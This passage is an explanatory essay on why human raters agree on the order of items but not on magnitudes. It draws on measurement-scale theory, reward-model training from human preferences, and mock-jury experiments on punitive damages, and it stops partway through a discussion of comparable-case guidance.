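# Why human ratings can agree on order but not on magnitude, and what this means for reward models

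## Order, magnitude and the numbers a reward model learns from

A rating turns a judgment into a number. For example, a juror names a sum in dollars to punish a company, and an annotator, who is paid to judge AI output, gives a chatbot's answer four points out of five. Two people who rate the same items agree on order when they put them in the same sequence from worst to best. They agree on magnitude when they also give the items similar numbers, or numbers that become similar after a stated correction, such as a change of unit. People often agree on order but not on magnitude. Mock jurors who largely agree on how much punishment a company deserves still set very different dollar awards.

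The distinction between order and magnitude matters in practice because developers use human judgments of a language model's answers to train the model further. This training needs numbers, which developers can get from scores, choices between two answers, statements of how much better one answer is, or sums of money. How much those numbers mean depends on how the raters arrived at them.

### Types of scale

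Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) gave psychology its standard vocabulary for this problem. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and ended about as divided as it began. Stevens narrowed the question to which changes one can make to the numbers on a scale while keeping the scale fit for its purpose.

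An ordinal scale records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order (a monotone transformation) preserves all of its information. In the classic example, mineral hardness, a geologist could rename grades 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 50 and 51 without losing any information.

On an interval scale, the differences between numbers are also meaningful. You can multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant (x′ = ax + b), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 in either system. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

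A ratio scale has a true zero, and its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive constant (x′ = ax), as in converting inches to feet. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

The type of scale limits which arithmetic makes sense. Any monotone transformation leaves the same item at the median but can change which item is at the mean. Stevens noted that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, nobody should average their values. He did not rule out averaging, because it often gave useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal.

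Raters can answer on a category scale or a magnitude scale, a distinction that Sunstein (2025) applies to fines and damages in *Noisy Law*. A category scale has fixed ends and labelled points, for example 0 to 6 from "none" to "extremely severe". A magnitude scale has a meaningful zero and no upper limit, and money can work as one. Experimenters who use magnitude scales often supply a modulus, a reference item with a fixed number. They might play a tone and call its loudness 10, so that a listener who finds the next tone twice as loud answers 20. Without a modulus, each listener picks their own starting number. If one calls the first tone 10 and another calls it 200, and both find a later tone two and a half times as loud, they answer 25 and 500. According to Sunstein, such judgments vary widely even where there is no reason to think that people disagree about anything meaningful.

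Neither category ratings nor magnitude estimates are guaranteed to form a particular type of scale. The labels on a category scale fix the order of its points, but they don't guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. People using a magnitude scale are encouraged to think in ratios, but each person uses their own unit.

### What a reward model does

A reward model learns from human judgments to give any output a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method. Developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns one score for a prompt and an answer together. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model so that chosen answers score above rejected ones, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring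 one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 2026 this is one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on text, along with others that train it to follow instructions or reward it for answers that a program can check.

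In Lambert's account, the largest decision in collecting the data is whether to ask for rankings or ratings. A rating scores one answer by itself, say from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent", while a comparison records a choice between two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any ratings as side information. Some also ask how much better one answer is than the other. One early project used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for answer A to a strong preference for answer B, then reduced the replies to a plain choice before training. Ratings can also be turned into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset of AI-generated judgments, paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, which keeps the order of the two but discards the size of the gap.

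### A simple model of a rating

The following formula separates what belongs to the item from what belongs to the rater:

number = unit × quality^exponent × error

Quality is a property of the item, while the unit and the exponent describe the rater's scale use, the habits by which a person turns a judgment into a number. The unit sets the general level of the numbers and the exponent sets their spacing. Error is the chance variation that would lead the same rater to give a different answer on another day.

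Suppose that four answers from a chatbot have qualities 1, 2, 4 and 8, and that three raters judge all four without error.

| Rater | Unit | Exponent | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 4 | Quality 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.1 | 10 | 14.1 |

All three raters agree on order. A and B also agree on magnitude once we correct for the unit, since B's numbers are ten times A's. Dividing each rater's numbers by that rater's own average gives 0.27, 0.53, 1.07 and 2.13 for both A and B, but 0.55, 0.78, 1.10 and 1.56 for C. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation does not make C match A either, since the worst answer gets −1.03 for A and −1.18 for C. Both corrections fail because C's numbers are five times the square root of A's, and shifting or rescaling numbers cannot undo a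 square root.

Logarithms can. The formula becomes

log number = log unit + exponent × log quality + log error

so that the unit is now a shift and the exponent a slope. Each doubling of quality doubles A's number and multiplies C's by about 1.4. An analyst with several ratings from each person can estimate both quantities and bring all three raters into line. Even then, the twelve numbers give no reason to treat A as accurate and C as the one who squeezes the scale. If C's numbers defined quality, A would be the odd one out, with an exponent of 2. Ratings can show that two people space the same items differently, but the correct spacing, if there is one, has to come from some other source.

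The spacing between ratings can change which model has the higher average. Suppose one language model always produces the answer of quality 4, while another produces the best answer half the time and the worst answer the other half. The second model has the higher average on A's numbers (4.5 against 4), but the first does on C's (10 against 9.6). Reinforcement learning raises average reward, so rewards on A's and C's scales would favour different models here, even though A and C never disagree about which of two answers is better. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires only their order.

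*PEBS* (2026) offers a correction for annotators who use a 0–100 scale in different ways. If developers pool such scores, the reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator. The method estimates a shift and a unit for each annotator, then pulls these estimates towards those of the group to avoid reading too much into a few ratings from one person. This suits the difference between A and B, but it would leave some of C's curve in place.

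### One rater with many items, many raters with one item each

In the example so far, each rater judges all four answers. If each rater instead judges only some of them, B may give the worst answer 10 and A may give the best answer 8. The order of the scores is then wrong too, although no rater made a mistake and all three would have ranked the answers identically.

Scores from different raters are most likely to misorder answers that are close in quality. If one rater drawn at random from A, B and C scores an answer and a different one scores an answer twice as good, the worse answer gets the higher score in three of the six possible pairings, which is no better than chance. When the two answers are the very worst and the very best, this happens in one of the six pairings.

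Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, studied the general problem, with conference reviewing as one of their applications. They described each reviewer by an unknown function that turns true value into a score. They assumed only that the function always increases, and let an adversary choose the rest. If each reviewer sees only one item, rankings are useless because no reviewer has compared two items. Wang and Shah proved that no deterministic rule for reading two such scores can guarantee better results than a random guess in every case. For example, choosing the item with the higher score works when B scores the best answer 80 and A scores the worst 1, but fails when they swap answers, because A scores the best 8 and B scores the worst 10.

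They also found that a rule with some randomness does beat guessing. It picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores; if the gap is d, one version uses ½(1 + d/(1 + d)). Suppose a coin toss decides whether rater A or rater B scores the best answer. With one assignment, the scores are in the right order with a gap of 79, and the rule is correct 99 per cent of the time. With the other, they are in the wrong order with a gap of 2, and the rule is correct 17 per cent of the time. Overall, it is correct 58 per cent of the time. This works because both raters give higher scores to better answers, so whenever one assignment puts the scores in the wrong order, swapping the raters puts them in the right order with a wider gap. Scores from unfamiliar raters therefore carry a little information about which answer is better, but the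 advantage over guessing can be arbitrarily small.

A more practical remedy is to use many raters per item. If raters are assigned to items at random, those with large and small units are spread roughly evenly over the items, and with enough raters the averages recover the order. But this works only if each rater uses the scale in the same way for every item, and sometimes the item itself changes how they use it. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) asked 527 people to show on an unnumbered slider how large a single number was, either 2 or −2. The average rating was higher for −2, at 2.37 against 1.58 on a slider that the software recorded from 1 to 10, though presumably nobody in the study believed that −2 is larger than 2. Their explanation is that −2 brings negative numbers to mind as a comparison, while 2 leads at least some people to think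 only of positive numbers, among which it is small. Extra raters would not average this away, because the effect is the same for everyone who sees −2.

The answer scale can have a similar effect. In a 1999 experiment, people rated 9 higher than 221. Leong and colleagues reproduced that result on the original 1-to-10 scale and reversed it on a 1-to-1000 scale. About half of the participants who saw 9 had answered "9", apparently because they mistook the range of the answer scale for the range of the numbers they were judging. Judgments of legal cases can also shift with what people compare the cases to. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argued in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001) that people who judge cases in isolation produce a pattern of outcomes that they would reject if they could see all of it.

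### Level, spacing and real disagreement

Two raters may give different numbers because they use a different unit or general level, space the items differently, or disagree about which item is better. If they have rated many of the same items, the right analysis can distinguish these causes.

Correlations do not show whether one rater scores higher overall than another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models that marked essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below it. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal the 219-point gap between these two. The judges' severity also varied with essay quality, by an amount that depended on the dataset, so adding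 a constant to each judge's scores would not fully correct them.

Differences of spacing call for a model with more parts. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing, on ratings of hate speech. Each comment came with ten questions, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The model concerns the odds that a rater picks one answer category over the category just below it:

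log-odds = comment score − question difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

Severity here corresponds to a level, and the thresholds describe the spacing of the answers. Nine language models rated 5,990 comments that people had already rated. The scales fitted to the AI and human ratings put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 would mean an identical order. At the severe end, however, the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the AI scale, which suggests that the models set a higher bar for them. On the violence question, the models agreed well with one another, but the thresholds between its answer categories were out of sequence, so the categories did not work as evenly rising steps.

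Raters can also really disagree about which answer is better. Suppose a fourth rater, D, gives the four chatbot answers 2, 1, 4 and 8. No increasing relabelling turns D's numbers into A's, because D rates the first answer above the second and A does not. A correction for scale use should preserve that difference. The difference might be an error, which we can check by asking D about the same pair again.

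If D had rated only the first answer, we couldn't tell whether the 2 came from a larger unit, a different spacing, a slip or a higher opinion of that answer. Even a handful of items per rater may be too few to tell. For example, a reviewer with a low average may be strict or may have been assigned weak papers. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried to correct for differences between reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful".

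## Mock jurors who agreed on blame but not on dollars

In most US states, a jury can order a company to pay an injured person compensatory damages, which make up for the harm, and punitive damages, which punish the company and discourage similar conduct. Punitive damages can be hard to predict. In *BMW of North America v. Gore*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996, an Alabama jury had awarded $4,000 in compensatory damages and $4 million in punitive damages to a man who wasn't told that his new car had been repainted.

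Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, looked for a source of this unpredictability. Jurors might disagree about how badly a company behaved, or they might agree about that but have no common way to express it in money. The researchers gave the same cases to different people and asked some to answer in dollars and others on a rating scale.

### Ten injuries and three questions

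The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter registration rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same study for a legal audience and reproduces several of the cases. In one, a drunk security guard at a circus mistakes a visitor for a threat to another customer and shoots him in the arm. The circus company knew that the guard drank on the job and had once waved his gun around, but had only warned him. In another, a motorcycle's brakes fail at a traffic light. The manufacturer had seen the fault in its own tests and decided that doing much more about it would be too expensive.

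The study used ten basic cases in 28 versions. Each case came with either a medium-sized defendant (annual profits of $10–20 million) or a large one ($100–200 million). Four of the cases also had versions with a milder or more severe injury. Participants were told to assume that the jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation in every case. They were also told that punitive damages require malice or reckless disregard for other people's welfare.

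Each participant judged one version of each case and answered only one question. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, and another used the same scale to rate how much punishment the company deserved. The rest named a sum in dollars. On average, 107 people answered each question about each version.

### Simulated juries

Real awards come from juries, so the researchers used a computer to assemble 12-person juries from the individual answers. For the dollar question, it drew 12 awards at random for each of the 28 versions, allowing the same award to be drawn more than once, and took the median as the jury's verdict. The researchers repeated this with new juries until they had 60 sets of 28 verdicts, and did the same for outrage and punishment. Then they correlated every set with every other set for the same question. A high correlation means that new juries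 trying the same cases would reach similar results.

| Question | Median correlation, 12-person juries | Median correlation, 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Dollar juries were much less consistent than the others. Even with 30 members, they were less consistent than 12-person juries that used ratings. The next table shows the range that covers 95 per cent of the simulated dollar verdicts in three of the cases.

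| Case | Firm | Average punishment rating | Low award | Median award | High award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circus shooting | Medium | 5.02 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1,575,000 |
| Circus shooting | Large | 4.95 | $200,000 | $560,000 | $2,750,000 |
| Motorcycle brakes | Medium | 4.86 | $230,000 | $760,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Motorcycle brakes | Large | 4.82 | $225,000 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Faulty airbag | Medium | 3.03 | $50,000 | $225,000 | $800,000 |
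| Faulty airbag | Large | 3.27 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |

The large motorcycle company could pay $225,000 with one set of 12 jurors and $4 million with another. A lenient jury could order it to pay less than a severe jury would order the large airbag company to pay, even though jurors rated the airbag case about a point and a half lower on punishment.

Larger groups reduce this problem. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, ranked the 28 versions by the median award from everyone who judged them in dollars. That ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking by average punishment rating and at 0.80 with the ranking by average outrage rating. So about a hundred people answering in dollars produce nearly the same order as about a hundred people giving ratings.

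A court has only one jury per case, however, and with juries of 12, verdicts given as punishment ratings correlated more strongly with the whole sample's median dollar awards (0.77) than verdicts given in dollars did (0.69). The researchers therefore proposed that jurors give ratings and that a formula convert them into dollars.

### Agreement between groups and between individuals

To compare social groups, the researchers averaged each group's ratings for each of the 28 versions and correlated the averages. For punishment, the median correlation between groups was 0.99. Groups that differed in income or age correlated almost perfectly, and the lowest correlation, between Black and Hispanic participants, was still 0.963.

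The correlation between men's and women's ratings was 0.974, but women's ratings were higher by 0.52 points for outrage and 0.37 for punishment. Women also set higher awards when the amounts were compared on a logarithmic scale. Sunstein and colleagues interpreted this as a real difference in severity and linked it to research in which women judged social risks to be more serious than men did. Women could also have used higher numbers to express the same opinions, but that would not obviously explain why their ratings were even higher when the injured person was female.

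Group averages can correlate highly even when individuals disagree a good deal. Kahneman and colleagues measured that disagreement in their 1999 paper by estimating how much of the variation in individual answers came from differences between the cases. The rest comes from some people giving higher numbers overall, people disagreeing about particular cases, and error. They then repeated the analysis after replacing each person's answers with ranks, from that person's mildest case to the most serious.

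| Question | Share of variation explained by the case, original answers | Share explained by the case, ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Dollars | 6% | 51% |

Knowing which case a juror had judged therefore barely helped predict the dollar award, but it predicted fairly well how that award ranked among the juror's other awards. Once each juror's awards were ranked, they carried about as much information about the cases as the ratings did.

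These shares also show why groups can agree so much better than individuals. If the case explains a share *s* of the variation in individual answers, the averages of *n* people should correlate with the averages of *n* other people at about

*ns* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)

For punishment ratings, *s* is 0.49. If about 50 men and 50 women rated each version, the formula gives a correlation of 0.98 between their averages, close to the 0.974 the researchers found. Averaging is enough to turn moderate agreement between two people into near-perfect agreement between two groups. For dollars, *s* is 0.06 and each jury had 12 people, so the formula gives 0.43. This is close to the observed 0.42, even though the simulated juries used medians instead of averages.

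Ranking the awards removes the scale each juror used and the gaps between their awards, but 49 per cent of the variation in the ranks is still unrelated to the case. The 51 per cent that the case explains implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two people's rankings. If judgments follow a bell curve, two such people would put a random pair of cases in the same order about two times in three. The remaining disagreement may be partly error and partly real differences of opinion. The experiment could not separate the two because nobody judged the same case twice.

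### How outrage becomes a sum of money

The researchers' explanation begins with what they called the outrage model. When people learn of a company's misconduct, they feel some degree of outrage, which depends mostly on shared social norms. Outrage makes them want to punish the company, and that wish leads to a dollar award. Other considerations enter along the way, so answers to the three questions should be similar but not identical.

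The cases came in different versions to test this model. The severity of the injury had no effect on outrage, a small effect on punishment ratings and a larger effect on dollar awards. The average award was $727,599 for the milder injuries and $1,171,251 for the more severe ones. Similarly, people can find attempted murder as outrageous as murder, but it usually brings a lighter sentence.

Company size affected only the dollar awards. Participants thought that large and medium-sized firms deserved the same punishment for the same conduct, but the average award was $1,009,994 against a large firm and $526,398 against a medium-sized one. They apparently reasoned that a sum that hurts a medium-sized company might barely affect a large one. The large firms had ten times the profits but paid only about twice as much. Still, the difference in awards shows that dollar answers can contain relevant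 information that a punishment rating leaves out.

Jurors who read the same version of a case named very different sums, and neither injury nor company size explains the difference. The researchers attributed it to the lack of a modulus, since the court does not tell jurors what a case of known seriousness is worth. Each juror therefore chooses their own unit, like a listener who rates tones without a reference tone. Sunstein and colleagues called this "scaling without a modulus" and considered the choice of unit largely arbitrary.

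### Arbitrary units or different beliefs

If jurors differ mainly in their units, a juror whose awards are twice as high on average should also spread them over twice as wide a range. Consistent with this, Kahneman and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 between a juror's average award and the standard deviation of that juror's awards. The awards also had a long tail of very high sums, as judgments on magnitude scales usually do.

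But those patterns do not show that the units are arbitrary. Two jurors might agree that a company deserves severe punishment, but one believes that $500,000 would make its managers change their behavior, while the other believes that they would ignore anything under $5 million. The second juror would award ten times as much in every case, just as if the two had picked different units at random. Yet they disagree about a fact, and evidence about how companies respond to penalties might lead them to agree. The mock jurors had reason to consider such facts, because their instructions listed deterrence as one of the two purposes of punitive damages.

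Later experiments count against one version of this alternative. Economists who favour punitive damages as a deterrent argue that the award should be higher when a company was likely to escape detection. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an experiment that gave people the same case with different probabilities of detection, which made no difference to their awards. In another experiment, a strong majority rejected the idea of reducing penalties when detection was likely. People evidently do not calculate awards as this theory recommends, but they may still disagree about how large a sum a company would notice.

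Kahneman and colleagues also checked whether a juror's average award was related to the juror's characteristics or views. They found no significant correlation with demographic characteristics or with the importance jurors attached to features such as malice and harm. This supports the view that jurors' dollar scales have arbitrary units, although it fits poorly with the 1997 account, which reports that women's awards were higher on a logarithmic scale.

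They cited the influence of irrelevant numbers as further evidence. In a study of donations to save 50,000 seabirds a year, people offered $20.30 on average if first asked whether they would pay $5, and $143.12 if first asked about $400. Answers that change so easily probably did not come from a settled view of what the birds were worth. Even so, the three authors wrote that they lacked the data to say how much of the variation in dollar answers was arbitrary rather than meaningful. To find out, researchers would have to ask jurors how they expected a given sum to affect the company, and check whether those who agreed on this also gave similar awards.

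### Predictable logarithms and unpredictable dollars

Awards by real juries can look more orderly than those in the experiment. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues analysed such awards in *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (1997). According to Sunstein and colleagues, Eisenberg's team found that the logarithms of the awards roughly followed a bell curve and that objective features of a case predicted them rather well. Eisenberg's team concluded that critics had overstated how unpredictable punitive damages are. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same data.

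The choice of scale matters because a few enormous awards dominate any calculation in raw dollars. The gap between $10 million and $100 million is a hundred times the gap between $100,000 and $1 million, but the two gaps are equal on a logarithmic scale. When Kahneman and colleagues took logarithms of the mock jurors' awards, the share of variation explained by the case rose from 6 to 42 per cent. At 42 per cent, the formula for group averages gives a correlation of 0.90 between 12-person juries, so on a logarithmic scale juries setting dollar awards would be about as consistent as juries rating punishment.

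The 1999 paper calls the 0.42 correlation between dollar juries a rank correlation, which would mean that the juries often ordered the cases differently. This is hard to reconcile with the figure for logarithms, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the verdicts. If the logarithms agree closely, the ranks should too. The 0.42 is more likely an ordinary correlation of raw dollars, which a few very high verdicts can lower. If so, the simulated juries disagreed much less about order than a rank correlation of 0.42 would imply.

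If each juror scales awards by an arbitrary unit, taking logarithms turns that unit into a constant shift, and ranking each juror's awards removes it. Moving from logarithms to ranks raises the share of variation explained by the case only from 42 to 51 per cent. This suggests that differences in jurors' general levels account for a modest part of the variation in logarithms, though the comparison is rough because ranking also discards the spacing between awards. Most of the remaining variation comes from jurors responding differently to particular cases, and a reference award would not necessarily remove those differences.

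Sunstein and colleagues agreed that the logarithms were fairly predictable and saw no conflict between the real awards and their experiment. But they replied that defendants and plaintiffs "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". An estimate that is usually right to within a factor of three is good on a logarithmic scale, but it leaves a company that expects to pay $1 million facing anything from about $330,000 to $3 million. Identical cases can then end in a modest loss or a disastrous one. They considered this unfair and thought it might make even very large firms too cautious.

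### Cases judged alone

Real jurors usually see one case and have nothing to compare it with. To imitate this, the researchers put each participant's first case in a separate envelope, and participants judged it before they saw the other nine. The researchers could then compare ratings of a case seen alone with ratings of the same case seen among others.

Mock jurors tended to rate a case nearer the middle of the scale when they judged it alone. Seeing cases together made the serious ones seem more serious and the mild ones milder. Sunstein and colleagues concluded that comparison helps people tell cases apart without changing their basic moral views. They also concluded that judging cases alone makes awards only slightly more erratic, a much smaller effect than that of using dollars.

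All ten of those cases were personal injuries. Kahneman and colleagues describe a later experiment that mixed two kinds of harm, where comparison had a much stronger effect. In it, 114 people set punitive damages for a child's serious injury from a faulty safety cap, for a business fraud, or for both. The instructions put compensation at $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud. Among people who saw only one case, the median award was $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Among those who saw both, 75 per cent punished the injury more heavily, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud.

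Correcting for each juror's unit cannot repair this kind of reversal, because the order itself has changed. The researchers' explanation is that people judge a fraud against other frauds and an injury against other injuries until something makes them compare the two. They found similar effects in ratings of outrage and punishment, so a bounded scale does not solve the problem either. The close agreement in the 1998 study covered only one kind of case.

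### From written cases to courtrooms

Unlike real jurors, the participants read only a few paragraphs about a case, heard no lawyers, and were not screened for bias. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledged that opposing arguments could make awards either more or less variable. Real jurors also know how much the plaintiff has demanded and have usually set the compensation themselves, and both numbers tend to influence punitive awards. This influence could make awards easier to predict, but the numbers have little bearing on how much punishment the company deserves.

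The mock jurors also did not talk to each other. The simulations assumed that a jury would settle on the median of its members' views, but *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) found that discussion pushed dollar verdicts above that median.

Exxon, which as a large company had an interest in limits on punitive damages, paid for the 1998 study. The researchers thanked it for its support and wrote that it bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book that collected this and related experiments, the law professor Feigenson (2003) declined to prejudge the work by its funding. He thought the reported differences between jurors' behaviour and the researchers' standards were real, but he found the interpretation slanted against juries in places. In his view, the book judged awards by how well they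 served deterrence, which calls for consistent and predictable sums, and neglected retribution as a legitimate purpose.

Other legal scholars defend the dollar awards. *Jury Damage Awards as Community Judgments* (2014) argues that the sums juries award, including punitive damages against large corporations, are products of community views. The experiment partly supports this, since the median awards of large groups followed the same order as their punishment ratings. But the wide range of simulated verdicts suggests that any one jury's award is a poor measure of what the community thinks.

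Sunstein has since extended the argument beyond punitive damages. In *Noisy Law*, he lists fines for environmental harm and safety violations, and damages for libel, pain and suffering, and sexual harassment, as areas where officials or jurors may be scaling without a modulus. He adds that a theory of optimal deterrence might reduce the variation, but that many of the people making these decisions do not accept such theories. It is less certain how far the agreement on blame extends to these areas, because the 1998 cases all concerned physical injuries, and the researchers expected that social groups might differ more in how severely they judged civil rights violations or environmental harm.

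## Three remedies tested on juries: discussion, reference awards and conversion from ratings

Jurors who agree on blame might give similar awards if the court changed how they choose a number. Real jurors talk to each other before they settle on a sum, which could pull extreme awards towards the middle. A judge could also tell them what juries awarded in similar cases, or ask them only for a punishment rating, which a formula would convert into dollars.

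### Discussion in six-person juries

For *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Exxon again paid for the work. The researchers used 15 personal injury cases, ten of them fuller versions of the Texas cases with closing arguments from both sides. In every case, the defendant was a large company and the compensation was $200,000. Each jury considered only one case.

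Working alone, each juror first answered one of two questions, either rating the deserved punishment from 0 ("none") to 8 ("extremely severe") or naming a sum of money. The jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict on that question. Afterwards, the jurors repeated both steps with the other question. The analysis covers the 401 juries that reached a verdict on both questions.

To test whether different juries would agree, the researchers repeatedly drew one jury for each of the 15 cases and correlated the resulting sets of verdicts. The correlation was 0.69 for punishment ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. Both are ordinary correlations. The researchers say they used the same method in their Texas analysis, which suggests that the 0.42 from Texas is an ordinary correlation too.

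As in Texas, juries agreed on order much better than on dollar amounts. The ranking of cases by average jury rating correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by median jury award. Differences between cases explained only 10 per cent of the variation in jury awards in raw dollars, but 54 per cent on a logarithmic scale, about the same as for jury ratings (53 per cent).

Discussion made the ratings no more consistent than simple averaging would have. Differences between cases explained 34 per cent of the variation in individual ratings. Given that share, the formula for group averages gives a correlation of about 0.76 between groups of six people who never talk. The correlation between juries that deliberated was 0.69. Schkade and colleagues remarked, half in jest, that courts could make awards more predictable by banning deliberation and averaging the jurors' answers.

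Discussion also moved the verdicts, as these five cases illustrate.

| Case | Average rating, individuals | Average rating, juries | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman injured by molten sulphur | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Child poisoned after safety cap fails | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Driver hit by train at crossing | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
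| Skin damage from baldness cure | 2.71 | 2.48 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Child burned when pyjamas catch fire | 1.10 | 0.77 | $0 | $0 |

Juries gave higher ratings than individuals in the serious cases and lower ratings in the mild ones. Psychologists call this group polarization, because discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already favoured. In the sulphur case, the average rating rose by only 0.31 points, but the median award rose more than sixfold. In 21 per cent of juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest sum any member had named beforehand.

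Research on other groups offers two explanations. People may adjust their position after hearing where others stand, because they want to compare well with the group. A group that leans one way will also tend to hear more arguments for that side. Neither gives much reason to expect a better award, since a juror with a persuasive argument for severe punishment may still have no good reason to prefer $5 million to $1 million. Schkade and colleagues had no independent standard for the right award, so they could not tell whether discussion had made awards better or worse.

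### Why awards spread out as they rise

A dollar award can't fall below zero, but it can rise without limit. Discussion can therefore lower small awards only a little, while any increase in large awards also widens the dollar gap between juries. Suppose that juries' awards for one case range from a third of the typical award to three times it. If the typical award is $1 million, the range is about $333,000 to $3 million. If discussion raises the typical award to $5 million and the relative differences stay the same, the range becomes about $1.7 million to $15 million.

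Schkade and colleagues checked whether the higher level of jury awards could explain their wider spread. They compared the average award in each case with the standard deviation, separately for individuals and juries. The average explained 66 per cent of the differences in standard deviation for individuals and 79 per cent for juries, and both groups fell on essentially the same line. Jury awards therefore varied about as much as individual awards with the same average, which means that discussion did not add much random noise and the extra spread came mainly from the higher level of the awards.

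Whether discussion makes awards more erratic thus depends on the measure. In the safety-cap case, the middle 80 per cent of individual awards ran from $50,000 to $10 million, a 200-fold range. Jury awards ran from $1 million to $50 million, a wider range in dollars but only a 50-fold one. The relative range was narrower for juries in all seven cases where the lower figure for individuals was above zero. But pooling six opinions should narrow the range even without discussion. Schkade and colleagues compared each jury's verdict with the median award of its own members. The standard deviation was $2.7 million for the medians and $14.1 million for the verdicts.

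An earlier experiment, reported in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages* (Diamond, Saks and Landsman, 1998), is consistent with this. People saw a mock trial about lung disease from a fireproofing material. After the researchers limited the most extreme individual awards, the standard deviation of awards for pain and suffering was 179 per cent of the average for jurors and 147 per cent for juries. In dollars, though, the standard deviation was higher for juries ($714,556) than for jurors ($521,359), because juries awarded more on average. Only 24 juries awarded damages in this comparison, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

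A jury that has agreed on a rating still has no settled way to convert it into a dollar award. The next table groups the Phoenix juries by punishment rating.

| Jury's punishment rating | Juries | 10th percentile award | Median award | 90th percentile award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 4 | 90 | $200,000 | $825,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 5 | 75 | $250,000 | $1,333,333 | $10,000,000 |
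| 6 | 74 | $500,000 | $2,750,000 | $25,000,000 |
| 7 | 20 | $1,000,000 | $2,250,000 | $25,000,000 |
| 8 | 12 | $1,000,000 | $15,000,000 | $100,000,000 |

Among juries that chose 4, the most common rating, the highest award was $100 million. Juries could give the same rating to quite different injuries, which may explain some of the variation, but awards varied about as much within a single case. Settling on a rating before discussing dollars also made no significant difference.

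### Awards from comparable cases

Awards in similar cases could give jurors the modulus they lack. Michael Saks and colleagues tested this in 1997 with mock jurors who set damages for pain and suffering. Different groups learned the average award for similar injuries, the range that contained 80 per cent of awards, both the average and the range, four example awards, or a maximum award. A control group received no guidance.

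In *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, Bavli and Mozer report that the range, the range with the average, and the examples each reduced variability with little or no effect on the size of awards. They do not list the average by itself among the successes. The maximum worked poorly and sometimes made awards larger and more variable, perhaps because jurors took it as a hint about what was normal.

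Saks and colleagues had used pilot studies to find reference awards that suited their cases, but a court might choose unsuitable ones. In 2019, Bavli and Mozer published a larger online experiment that included deliberately misleading guidance. In the main part, 5,458 participants each set an award in one of two cases. In the punitive damages case, a carmaker had concealed a fault in its airbags. The median award without guidance was $1 million. Some participants saw earlier awards centred on that sum, while others saw awards centred on $100,000.

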